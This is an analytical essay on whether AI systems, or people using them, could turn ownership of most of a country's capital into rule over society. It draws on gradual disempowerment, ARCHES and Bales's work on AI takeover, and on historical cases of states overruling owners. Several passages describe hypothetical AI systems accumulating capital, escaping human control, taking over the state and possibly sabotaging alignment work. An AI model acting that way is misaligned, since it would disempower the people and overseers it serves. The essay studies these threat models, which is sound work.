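# Does owning most of an economy's capital amount to control of society?

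## What it means to own capital and to control a society

Some accounts of AI risk describe a gradual takeover, in which people lose power to AI systems through many lawful or tolerated steps. In one version, AI systems earn money, invest it and come to own a growing share of a country's wealth, which gives them power over the country. That last step depends on whether people who own most of an economy thereby control the society around it, a question that long predates AI.

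Suppose that AI systems, or a few people using them, held 90 per cent of a country's capital, including nearly all its factories, offices, farmland and data centres. They could turn away job applicants, raise rents and shut down a steelworks. It is much less clear that they could stop parliament from taxing the steelworks or order the police to arrest a member of parliament. People use the word "control" for both kinds of power, which makes it easy to assume that anyone who controls property also controls the government.

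### Capital, wealth and income

Capital is everything productive that someone can own, apart from labour: land, buildings, machines, chips, software, and the shares that confer ownership of them. The economist Trammell uses nearly the same definition in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, and gives a barber shop's chair and scissors as an example.

Wealth is a stock, what a person owns minus debts at one moment, while income is a flow that arrives over a month or a year. American households' net worth reached $196 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, or 828 per cent of their annual disposable income, according to the Reuters columnist McGeever in *ROI-Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending*. Wealth and capital overlap but are not identical. A government bond is wealth to the person who holds it, but it is a claim on future taxes and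 produces nothing itself. Most of the figures that follow use wealth as a proxy for capital because statisticians mostly measure wealth.

The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital and not to workers. By Trammell's account, it has ranged from 20 to 40 per cent in the developed world. If every unit of capital earned the same return, a group that owned a fraction *s* of the capital would receive *s* × *α* of national income, where *α* is the capital share. A group that owned 90 per cent of the capital would therefore receive 18 to 36 per cent of national income, and would need workers to earn even that. The rest would go to workers and the owners of the remaining capital. Trammell expects the capital share to approach 100 per cent once machines can do all the work, and 90 per cent of the capital would then bring in nearly 90 per cent of the income.

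Dominance in one product matters much less than dominance in capital as a whole. Trammell notes that two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, and that this has very little effect on the distribution of income. He adds in passing that highly concentrated ownership of capital, unlike carrots, would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power. Whether it would do so is the question in dispute.

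### How much the largest owners hold now

Ninety per cent is far more than any small group of Americans owns. The richest 1 per cent of households hold 32.5 per cent of household wealth, the highest share since the US Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The bottom half hold 2.3 per cent. The top 1 per cent held 22.5 per cent in 1990, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, which puts the group today at about 1.4 million households with at least $12 million each.

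The share of wealth held by the rich depends heavily on where the line is drawn. In the third quarter of 2025 the top 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of wealth, roughly as much as the bottom 90 per cent, CBS News reported. The richest tenth therefore held about 68 per cent. The top 0.1 per cent, about 137,000 households, own $28 trillion, around 15 per cent of the total, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Reich gegen superreich*, a German summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. In *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, Osmonbekov (2026) found from Federal Reserve data that this group's wealth has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 per cent grew by 68 per cent.

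Company shares are more concentrated than wealth in general, because households in the middle keep much of their wealth in their homes. According to McGeever, the richest 1 per cent hold more than half of all household equity, and the richest tenth hold more than 87 per cent. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series, the 40 per cent of American households between the middle and the top tenth held 11.6 per cent at the start of 2026, down from 17.2 per cent in 1989 and a peak of 21.2 per cent in 2002. Trammell compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

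The richest tenth of Americans already own 87 per cent of shares, close to the 90 per cent of the example. But they make up nearly 14 million households. They vote for different parties, work in competing firms and take no instructions from a common source, and most have never thought of themselves as a bloc. A handful of AI systems with the same 87 per cent would be a different kind of owner. Any argument that a share of capital gives power over a society needs to account for how many owners hold that share and whether they can act together.

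The figures have some limitations. The Federal Reserve builds them by combining national balance sheets with a household survey it runs every three years, and its *Distributional Financial Accounts* announcements explain that it extrapolates every quarter after the 2022 survey. It counts pension entitlements separately from shares, so the figures for share ownership somewhat understate how many people have a stake in company profits. The data cover only household wealth, which leaves out whatever governments and foreigners own.

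The French economist Thomas Piketty, who uses different methods from the Federal Reserve, estimates that the top 1 per cent of Americans held nearly half the country's wealth in 1928 and 1929, The Spokesman-Review reports. Trammell, drawing on Piketty, describes the United States as more unequal than other developed countries, and wealth as more concentrated than income in every time and place on record. American wealth is therefore among the most concentrated in rich countries today, but a few people are still far from holding 90 per cent of it.

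### What an owner holds

Ownership means title to an asset that a court would recognise. Lawyers often describe it as a bundle of rights to use the thing, take the income from it, sell it and keep other people away from it. Someone can own an asset while other people hold or limit some of these rights. When a landlord lets a house, the tenant gets the use of it and can keep out strangers and, most of the time, the landlord too. The landlord remains the legal owner and keeps the rent and the right to sell. If there is a mortgage, the bank has first claim on the money from a sale, and the local planning office decides whether anyone may turn the front room into a shop.

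Companies split the bundle of ownership rights further. A shareholder in a carmaker gets dividends and a vote, and can sell the shares, but has no right to take a car from the plant. The company owns the assembly line, and its managers run it. Owning 90 per cent of a country's shares is therefore different from owning 90 per cent of its machines.

Of an owner's rights, the right to exclude others would matter most in the 90 per cent case. Owners who can keep others out of nearly every workplace, field and apartment block can set hard terms for letting them in. But owners ordinarily depend on force they do not command to enforce this right. A landlord who wants to evict a tenant applies to a court, and the court sends officers. Views on whether owners rule differ largely over how much this dependence limits their power.

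### Three degrees of control

The literature on AI takeover tends to define power very broadly. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) initially does the same, treating power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, with money as a standard example. Anyone with 90 per cent of the capital is then enormously powerful by definition, so we need narrower terms to ask whether such an owner also controls the government.

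Control of an asset is the practical ability to decide what happens to it, whoever legally owns it. For example, a supermarket manager has control when she sets the opening hours of a shop in a building that a pension fund owns.

Constraint on policy is the ability to make some government choices too damaging to adopt, without holding office. In a town with one large employer, for example, the council might consider a new local business tax, work out what would happen if the plant moved away, and drop the idea. The employer may never have made a threat, or even known about the tax. Bales, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, treats power over others as an ability that exists whether or not anyone exercises it. This makes constraint hard to study, because its clearest effects are proposals that nobody made.

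Rule is the ability to make laws and direct the force that upholds them. The same council has a little of this ability, because it can ban parking on the high street and tow any car left there, including the plant director's.

The employer in this town can block a tax, but it must still pay the fine to get its director's car back. Constraint rules out some options and leaves the government to choose among the rest. A firm that can make a tax too expensive does not gain a say over the school curriculum or the power to conscript anyone. But constraint is a matter of degree. If owners could make every option but one too costly, on every subject that mattered to them, the officials who chose the remaining option would be governing in name only. There is no sharp line where that begins, and some disputes over whether owners "rule" are about where to draw it.

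Bales calls humanity disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humans could have that influence through democracy, a single human dictator or some other arrangement. AI systems could disenfranchise humanity by ruling, or by constraining human governments so tightly that they had nothing important left to decide.

### AI systems that own, and people who own through them

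The phrase "AI systems, or a few people using them" in the example covers two separate cases. Bales also distinguishes AI systems that seize power for themselves from a group of people who use AI systems to seize it from everybody else.

Courts recognise people and legal entities such as companies as owners, so an AI system today would generally have to hold assets through one of these. A trading system that runs a fund on its own controls assets it does not own, and ownership records would list no AI owners. A more useful check is whether some person could dismiss the system, take the assets back and spend them on something else. An investor who can do so owns the assets through AI, even if she rarely looks at the accounts. If nobody can, and the system directs the proceeds to ends that no person chose, it is the owner in practice, though not in law. Many cases would fall in between, such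 as an heir who has the legal right to dismiss the system but does not know how to manage without it.

### Four tests for a historical case

No AI system has yet held a large part of any country's capital, so the only evidence about what dominant owners can do comes from landlords, industrialists and investment funds. These owners needed other people to work and fight for them, could be imprisoned, and eventually died. AI systems might have none of these limits and might also find it easier to act together.

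Four questions make the historical cases comparable.

1. Could the owners choose who governed? Picking ministers counts, and so does deciding who may vote. Giving money to a candidate who then loses does not.
2. Could they block laws? A formal veto counts, and so does the prospect of lost investment. Laws fail for all sorts of reasons, though, so the best evidence is a law that a government wanted, had the votes for and gave up anyway.
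3. Could they keep their property when the government wanted it? Here the price matters. An owner whom the state pays in full has lost an asset and kept a fortune.
4. Could they direct armed force? Guards at a mine gate are not enough. The test is whether armed men would obey the owners against the government.

The employer in the small town passes only the second test, and only on one subject, so it constrains the town. Owners who pass both the first and fourth tests rule their society.

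The third test needs the most care because governments usually try to take property only when they expect to succeed. Where owners were so strong that no minister dared to try, there is no attempt on record, so the recorded attempts probably make states look stronger than they were.

Political power can also produce wealth. In an email quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Piketty argued that great fortunes grow easily once the very rich have captured the state and keep their taxes low, though he added that politics can reverse quite quickly. So if a country's richest families also run its government, that is weak evidence that wealth put them in power, unless the record shows that they were rich before they governed.

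## The case that dominant ownership turns into rule

People who expect dominant owners to end up ruling usually start with why governments serve their citizens. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and people who can refuse these roles can ask for something in return. If AI systems did the work instead, citizens would have much less to bargain with.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this case at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because machines become the more competitive choice in each. They argue that this can happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and no single advance in capability is dramatic.

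### How people could lose their hold on production and the state

The process starts when firms replace workers with machines that do the job better or for less. A firm that keeps human staff on principle has higher costs than its rivals and eventually loses to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on decision-makers in government and the media, so that the organisations that survive are the ones that handed most of their work to AI.

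When people lose their jobs, they also lose influence as consumers. Firms make what they can sell, so households steer production by what they buy, and most households get their spending money from wages. If AI systems owned 90 per cent of the capital and capital earned 30 per cent of national income, people would still receive 73 per cent of that income, from wages and their own tenth of the capital, and firms would have good reason to keep making shoes and baby food. After full automation, with no wages left, people would receive 10 per cent, and AI systems would have far more say over production while owning the same share of capital.

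The change would affect governments through their revenue. A government that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to make sure that citizens have a voice. They also expect politicians to rely on AI systems to advise on which laws to pass, draft them, and even explain existing law. Human judgement might come to look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

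People could try to use their influence in one area to protect themselves in another, for instance by voting for a tax on automation. But the companies that gain from automation would have more and more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Each rule they defeated would make them richer and better able to defeat the next. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that it could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended. They think it could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and might no longer be able to secure them.

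### Losing the power to bid

Critch and Krueger (2020) had already described a similar outcome in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They list "economic displacement of humans" (type 2b) among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely. In this condition, most people have "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species". People ordinarily keep resources for human use by bidding for them. A farmer who rents a wheat field has to pay at least as much as a company that wants to cover it with solar panels, and a population with a tenth of the income would lose many such bids.

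In the scenario, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations, which run without human staff, to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Other autonomous corporations move into mining, oil and forestry and sell raw materials to the rest. If a group of these corporations could sustain and expand an economy without people, people would have nothing to offer them in trade and so no leverage over them. The corporations' pollution and use of resources could then kill people without anyone intending it. Critch and Krueger allow that the corporations might coordinate to provide something like welfare and environmental protection, but the corporations would not need to do this to keep people economically productive.

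Governments hardly appear in this scenario. Critch and Krueger ask the reader to imagine that autonomous corporations have already outcompeted and replaced all human institutions, which assumes the disputed step from economic dominance to political rule. They present the scenario as a danger to avoid and do not predict it.

The essayist L Rudolf L argues, contrary to a common assumption, that money will matter more once AI can replace human labour, because at present money is bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it. Investors struggle to recognise exceptional people, who are rare and often care more about their own projects than about pay. By contrast, anyone with enough chips could run as many copies of a first-rate AI researcher as they liked and set them to work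 on anything.

After full automation, ordinary people would lose the leverage over the state that strikes and mutinies give them. L Rudolf L points out that industrial states grew strong by having educated and fairly free workers, whereas feudal states did so by exploiting peasants. He argues that once work is fully automated, a state that wanted to compete would spend on AI systems and treat its people as irrelevant.

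He expects the rich to gain power over physical and intellectual achievements, but not necessarily over people, as long as liberal institutions stay strong. He also thinks politics may be among the careers AI disrupts least, partly because politicians decide what AI is allowed to do.

### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out a complete argument from ownership to rule, but their claims supply most of one.

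1. AI systems hold most of a country's capital, in law or in practice. (Economic; it depends on how fast they could accumulate wealth.)
2. AI systems do nearly all the work, so nearly all income goes to the holders of capital. (Economic.)
3. Firms produce for whoever has the income, so production comes to serve the ends of AI systems. (Economic.)
4. The state draws most of its revenue from AI activity and relies on AI systems to administer its laws and fill its armed forces. (Political.)
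5. States look after the groups they depend on and neglect the others. (An inference from past societies.)
6. The state therefore neglects its human citizens and defers to AI systems. (Political.)
7. AI systems end up deciding what the law says and whom the police and army obey, and people can no longer reverse this. (Political.)

Kulveit and colleagues could be right about their main point even if the last claim is false. People would lose their influence over civilisation if laws and budgets followed competitive pressures that nobody directed, even if no AI system ruled in any recognisable sense. The stronger claim, that owning capital gives AI systems the power to rule, depends on every premise on the list.

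The step from a state that depends on AI to one that defers to AI is the least secure. A country that lives off oil depends on its wells, but its government has to please whoever can shut them off, and often the government can do that itself. If ministers could switch AI systems off, replace them or redirect their output, automation would free ministers from depending on their citizens without making them answer to the AI systems. So the history of states that did not need their people's labour is better evidence that governments would neglect citizens than that AI systems would rule. AI systems would inherit the leverage that workers have today only if they could refuse work and nobody could overrule them.

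### Power to do things and power over people

Bales identifies an ambiguity in the word "power" that makes this jump easy to miss. "Power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things, while "power over" is the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do. One person can gain "power to" without anyone else losing it. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains it, and so do the patients who recover. But illegitimate power over someone, which Bales calls domination, always disempowers that person.

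Bales shows that a tempting argument about AI is invalid because the meaning of "power" changes partway through. The argument is that when one side gains power another loses it, that AI systems will gain power, and that people will therefore lose it. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that resources such as money and technology are useful for almost any goal, but this concerns power to do things. Capital is power in the same sense. An owner of ten thousand factories can make a great many things, but we need a further argument to show that the owner can give orders to a judge.

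Suppose that automation makes the economy twenty times larger while people's share of income falls from 73 to 10 per cent. Their income would almost triple, from 0.73 to 2 times the size of the original economy. They could buy more of anything that machines can produce in quantity, but not necessarily more land, because its supply is fixed and AI systems with 90 per cent of the income could outbid them for it. Bales accepts that an owner who acquires a resource in limited supply can leave others worse off. Ownership on this scale could therefore make it hard for people to live as they wish, even if the owners had no power to command them.

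Bales also asks why AI systems would want power over people. They might want human labour, or to stop people from interfering with their plans. Both motives apply only if the systems' capabilities fall in a middle range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI system below it could not overpower people, and one far above it would have little to gain from their work or to fear from their anger. Full automation would remove the first motive even as it took away people's bargaining power, because human work would be worth almost nothing. The second motive could persist, because a government that can tax or confiscate an AI system's assets is an obstacle to its plans for them.

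Even then, AI systems might do better by trading with people than by using force. Bales notes that people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and could ally with some AI systems against others. He concedes that economic pressure can give one party power over another, and mentions critics who say this of China's Belt and Road lending and of the international financial institutions backed by the United States. But anyone who relies on economic pressure has to explain how it would disempower people, which complicates the argument. Kulveit and colleagues attempt such an explanation with their account of a state that stops needing its citizens.

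Much also depends on the AI systems' goals. A trading system told to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or scale, has a reason to shape the whole of society, while one that advises on a single trade in the next minute does not. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have such unlimited goals, and he finds the existing arguments for the most radical forms of human disempowerment speculative.

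### Whether the owners would be AI systems

The argument assumes that AI systems would hold most of the capital, which its critics doubt. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, objects that an end to human wages does not by itself transfer any property to machines. If people still owned all the capital, they would receive all of national income, though very unequally. If AI systems did earn wages, these might barely cover their computing costs, since firms could quickly add more systems, and governments could tax any surplus. Competition would not force people to give up ownership either, because an investor can let an AI system trade unsupervised and still keep the profits.

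Kulveit replied that people would struggle to hold a share of the whole economy through a technological upheaval, and that much more would depend on the state, because both property and taxation rely on it. He added that income can belong to someone in name only. British officials still collect customs in the king's name, as they did in the Middle Ages, but the king no longer sets the duties or spends the money.

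Readers disputed both points. The notes' author asked why more would depend on the state when property already depends on it completely. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That explains why a failure of the state would hurt more, but it doesn't show that failure would become more likely. On the king, another reader pointed out that English monarchs did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and a later rebellion drove out James II. The customs example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the control that came with it, but it is poor evidence that such losses happen peacefully.

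Another critic argued that societies would not give AI systems strong property rights before they trusted them. One of the paper's co-authors agreed about the law but expected competition to push decisions over to AI systems whatever the law said. He added that he had very little idea what the companies in his own share portfolio were doing. The critic answered that ignorant shareholders still get their dividends, and that something else would have to go wrong before the dividends stopped. The co-author is right that owners can lose track of their assets. But the argument holds only if owners could no longer get those assets back if they tried, and an inattentive shareholder can still sell.

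### Why powerful people would let go

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether, if most citizens lost their influence, the few dozen people at the head of the leading governments and AI companies would lose theirs too. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders of what was coming, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make it easier for them to cooperate. The author thinks that rule by a small human elite is much more plausible than the disempowerment of everyone. He guesses that, if developers had learned to make AI systems reliably do what they intended, universal disempowerment would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

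Kulveit doubts that the people at the top of large institutions really control them. He thinks these people often serve the institution, and that its AI systems would serve it too. If a government's AI systems were loyal to the state itself, officials would end up approving decisions they had not made. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects that both the state and its citizens would resist that. His critic wondered why officials would not notice and change the systems' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that they might notice but still accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI systems have everything afterwards. Once some leaders had taken such a deal, others would have to follow to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division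 is obviously right.

The critic who wrote the notes also questioned the claim that losses in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another. All three now serve people at least partly, and their influence on one another could just as well keep them doing so. Rich humans would pay for media that suited them and vote for politicians who protected their property. The co-author replied that the feedback could easily run in the other direction, and the critic agreed that nothing guaranteed a good outcome. Such feedback amplifies whatever change comes first, so the argument depends on the initial push, the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI.

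The same notes contain a version of the argument that their author found more convincing than he had expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and their AI systems do not seek power but do not fully share their users' interests either. The AI systems acquire capital because people stop minding who has it and come to accept that the systems keep some resources for their own purposes. The few who object invest less in AI and own a shrinking part of the economy. The author doubts that such half-aligned systems would last, since millions of them would be working on alignment. He thinks they might well solve it before people had given much away, unless they were deliberately sabotaging the work.

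## The case that states stand above owners

Owners rely on courts and police to keep other people off their property, but parliament decides what rights ownership includes. It can let walkers cross a farmer's land, cap the rent or tax the harvest, and the police will then enforce the new rules. On this view, if an AI system owned 90 per cent of a country's capital, its legal claims would still be worth only as much as the government was willing to enforce.

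### Property as an enforced claim

The philosophers Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The Myth of Ownership*, describe private property as a legal convention that the tax system partly defines. *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a law review article on the book, sets out the argument that people can be entitled only to what a legitimate system leaves them after tax. Pretax income is what people would have if there were no taxes. But without taxes there would be no government, without government there would be anarchy, and in anarchy nobody would have any income. This argument contradicts most people's view that their salary before tax is theirs and that the government then takes some of it away.

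The step about anarchy is too strong, since people can grow food and trade without a working state, but it is much more plausible for large modern fortunes. A farmer might defend a field with a shotgun, but not a patent or a block of shares, which exist only where courts recognise them.

Murphy and Nagel, however, are asking which taxes are just. Even if a parliament had every right to redefine property, the police could refuse to enforce the change. Anyone arguing that states stand above owners must also explain who has the weapons.

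### How the rich came to disarm

In *Oligarchy*, the political scientist Jeffrey Winters (2011) argues that the very rich have always shared one political aim, defending their wealth, and that their methods depend on who supplies the force that protects their property. For most of history they supplied it themselves. In a related essay, *Oligarchy and Democracy*, he writes that every great increase in wealth meant more spending on castles, militias and arms. Under the modern state, the rich gave up their weapons and submitted, at least in theory, to the same laws as everyone else. In exchange, the state protected their property from the poor, from other rich people and from the state itself.

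Winters calls the result a civil oligarchy and counts the United States as one. In *Civil Oligarchies*, a chapter of the book, he describes the oligarchs in such a system as "fully disarmed", so by his account the richest Americans have no armed force of their own to use against the government. He adds that if any oligarchs hold office, they never do so as oligarchs or on behalf of oligarchs.

Disarmed owners might arm themselves again. *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011), a review, reports that Winters expects oligarchs to do so if a state stops protecting their property. The review also recounts how Indonesia's wealthy class deserted the dictator Suharto, who had kept their fortunes safe for years, once his children's looting put that safety at risk. He then fell from power. So owners without soldiers can still help to bring down a ruler who needs their support. Rearming would be harder, because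 a fund manager has no tenants to lead into battle, as a medieval lord did, and would have to recruit an army in a country that already has one.

### Why governments usually leave property alone

States that could take almost anything usually settle for a modest share each year. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use the history of seventeenth-century England to explain why. Suppose a merchant expects a new warehouse to return 10 per cent if the king doesn't seize it. If the chance of seizure is greater than one in eleven, the merchant would lose money on average, so he doesn't build and the king has nothing to seize or tax. The king can promise to leave warehouses alone, but the merchant knows he can break his word once they are built, which economists call the commitment problem.

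A ruler who hopes to borrow again has some reason to keep promises, but that reason weakens in an emergency. A king might be able to either take 100 now or collect 10 a year indefinitely. If he discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the annual payments are worth 200, so he prefers them. If a war threatens his throne and he discounts at 20 per cent, they are worth only 50, so he takes the 100. Rulers also seized the wealth of creditors they could replace. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

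The early Stuart kings repeatedly broke their promises. James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year in 1617, and the Crown did not repay the principal until 1628. His son Charles I jailed leading men who refused to lend, or forced them into service abroad, and dismissed judges who ruled against him. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety. By then the Crown had been unable to borrow from London or abroad for some years.

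After the revolution of 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and could no longer sack judges at will. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent by the 1730s.

Historians dispute how much of this the revolution caused. Geoffrey Hodgson argues in *1688 and All That* that English property had been relatively secure since the thirteenth century. Other critics say that the main reforms came before the revolution and that interest rates did not improve sharply after it. Gary Cox answers them in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), defending the revolution's importance but crediting a different set of reforms. Stasavage finds in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*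 (2002) that giving more bodies a veto makes a government's promises credible only when parties align in certain ways, for instance between owners of land and owners of capital.

The basic logic holds despite these disputes. A government that wants investment next year has a reason not to confiscate this year, so its restraint can be a choice rather than a sign that it lacks the power. But English lenders did not trust the king to restrain himself, and they lent on a large scale only after he had lost the power to act alone. King and Parliament together could still tax them, and government spending rose from about £1.8 million to £7.9 million in nine years, but by then the owners' representatives had a veto. North and Weingast also doubt that the earlier uprising against Charles would have succeeded if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

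### Ant Group

China's treatment of the financial company Ant Group shows what a state can do to a very rich owner when the state has an army and owners have no veto. Ant ran Alipay, a payments app with about a billion users, and arranged consumer loans worth some 1.7 trillion yuan. Its founder, Jack Ma, controlled just over half the votes in Ant and was one of the richest people in China. He had also founded the online retailer Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant.

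In the autumn of 2020 Ant was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, the largest offering ever, at a price that valued the company at over $310 billion. In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October, Ma accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and criticised how regulators dealt with innovation. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and two Ant executives. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

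The regulators had a reason to act besides the speech. Ant's prospectus showed that about 98 per cent of the loans it arranged were funded by partner banks or sold to investors, so Ant earned fees while others carried most of the risk. On the day of the summons, officials published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of joint loans themselves. But these concerns were not new, and officials had let the offering proceed until that week.

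Ma then almost disappeared from public view for three months. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, and the central bank ordered Ant to reorganise as a financial holding company under its supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell to about 6 per cent. That July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries a further 7.1 billion yuan, and the company offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its 2020 valuation. Alibaba's shares lost about four fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, although pandemic lockdowns, new competitors and fears of expulsion from American exchanges also contributed.

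Officials didn't confiscate Ma's shares, and he remained a multibillionaire, but he lost control of the company and any prospect of defying its regulators. Two decades earlier, Vladimir Putin had forced Russia's oligarchs to submit, using methods that included prison and exile.

The effect on investment is harder to establish. According to China's National Bureau of Statistics, private investment in fixed assets grew by 7 per cent in 2021, after the listing was halted, and by 0.9 per cent in 2022, then shrank slightly in 2023 and 2024. A collapse in property development accounts for much of the slowdown. Excluding property development, private investment grew by about 9 per cent in 2023. Fear of the state may well have affected investors, but these totals don't separate its effect from that of the housing slump.

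China's leaders evidently thought they needed to restore confidence. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, and in May a law to promote the private sector took effect, with promises of equal treatment and protection for property. In September, Bloomberg reported that Ma was more involved in Alibaba than he had been for five years. But the party could change its mind again, as a Stuart king could, because no independent court or parliament would stop it.

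The Ant case is strong evidence that a state can overrule a single owner, even one with a billion customers, but weaker evidence that it could overrule an owner of most of the economy. China had large state-owned banks that could lend if Ant did not, and the officials who acted against Ma did not depend on him for revenue or their jobs.

### Whether the state is independent of owners

One objection is that owners may control the state that is supposed to stand above them. North and Weingast provide some evidence for this from England. They describe Parliament as representing wealth holders and write that the changes after 1688, which also made property more secure, "increased dramatically the control of wealth holders over the government".

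Winters goes further and, in Claassen's summary (*Property and Political Power*, 2021), sees modern democracy as an implicit bargain in which voters decide freely on other matters but must defer to the rich on protecting wealth. The American constitution, for example, moved control of money and bankruptcy law from the states, where indebted farmers had influence, to the federal government. Claassen adds that people with more wealth than they need for a normal standard of living can invest the excess in political influence, for instance through lobbying.

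The rich also work on the details of the law. In FORO's 2025 interview *Beyond Elites*, Winters describes an industry of lawyers, accountants and lobbyists that helps them avoid tax, and cites estimates that they hold $30–40 trillion offshore. He argues that powerful countries could close the tax havens, and that the power of oligarchs is the only logical explanation for why they haven't. But governments also compete for mobile capital and find it hard to act together, which could help explain it. A more recent example fits his argument better. In May 2026 he told Democracy Now! that Congress had passed a law in 2021 to reveal who really owned American companies, and that the Treasury exempted 99.9 per cent of them in March 2025.

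A defender can reply that all this influence works through the state. People hire lawyers to find loopholes because they can't simply refuse to pay tax. Officials can also withdraw what they grant, and Winters himself thinks that wars, economic collapses and mass movements leave oligarchs vulnerable, because leaders will then consider measures that nobody would take seriously in ordinary times. He adds, however, that these periods usually end with little changed. In Latin America, he says, democracy itself has usually been the first thing lost when voters used it to threaten the rich.

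The Latin American cases are stronger evidence against the idea that voters stand above owners than against the idea that states do. A government can be strong enough to expropriate anyone and still side with the rich, or, as in China, answer to neither owners nor voters. Anyone who relies on the state to restrain AI owners therefore has to show both that it could overrule them and that its leaders would want to.

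### Whether the law would hold against AI

Some readers of Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment have argued that the rule of law could let people live safely alongside much more powerful AI systems. The rest of society could already easily kill any one person and take their possessions, yet most people don't live in fear of this, because the law protects them. Similar laws could protect people's lives and property even if AI systems were collectively far more powerful, and people could live on their investments as pensioners do.

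Sceptics reply that chimpanzees could not have kept humans out of their forests by making a law. The comparison with pensioners also leaves out why the law works now. "Everyone else combined" is millions of people, including police officers and judges, who might need the same protection themselves and have not organised to rob one pensioner. AI systems that could act together and did not need human courts would be in a different position.

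In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to suppose that AI could do everything yet remain under human control and subject to property law as people understood it in 2025. He was responding to an essay in which Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that whoever owns most capital when full automation arrives, or their heirs, could eventually own nearly everything. Thompson considers a loss of control over AI more realistic. If abundance did arrive, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

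If property law is unlikely to survive such a change, legal title to 90 per cent of the capital is little guide to who will have power afterwards. But taxation, nationalisation and court orders belong to the same legal order, so Thompson's doubt applies equally to the state's tools for restraining owners. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Thompson in *Dos Capital*, would expect heavy taxes on extreme fortunes, or outright confiscation, if democratic control lasted. If it did not, he thinks the decision would fall to whoever had taken control, presumably the AI systems.

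Some people propose giving AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system that protects everyone else's. Mowshowitz doubts that this would protect human owners for long, because AI systems could agree to respect one another's property and take ours. He says this has commonly happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power. Edward I's Jewish creditors were such a group once he could raise money elsewhere. By contrast, the landowners and merchants who won security after 1688 had a Parliament, and a king who needed their taxes to fight France.

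## The case that owners constrain governments without ruling

English landowners after 1688 could stop a tax by voting against it in Parliament. Owners without a seat in parliament can sometimes stop one too, if ministers expect them to invest less because of it. Political scientists call this structural power, the influence owners have because governments need them to invest, whether or not they lobby. On this view, owners of 90 per cent of a country's capital could constrain its government on many subjects without ruling.

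The harm to the economy can come from a capital strike, in which owners invest less after policies they dislike, or from capital flight, in which they move their assets or themselves abroad. Despite its name, a capital strike needs no organiser. For example, a hotel owner who postpones an extension because she expects higher taxes takes part in one without knowing it.

### Why governments worry about investment

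The Polish economist Michał Kalecki, in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), argued that when a government leaves employment to private firms, the number of jobs depends largely on the "state of confidence". If owners become nervous, they invest less, so builders and machine makers lay off workers, who then spend less in the shops, and more jobs are lost. Ministers therefore avoid anything that might unsettle owners, which gives owners "powerful indirect control" over policy.

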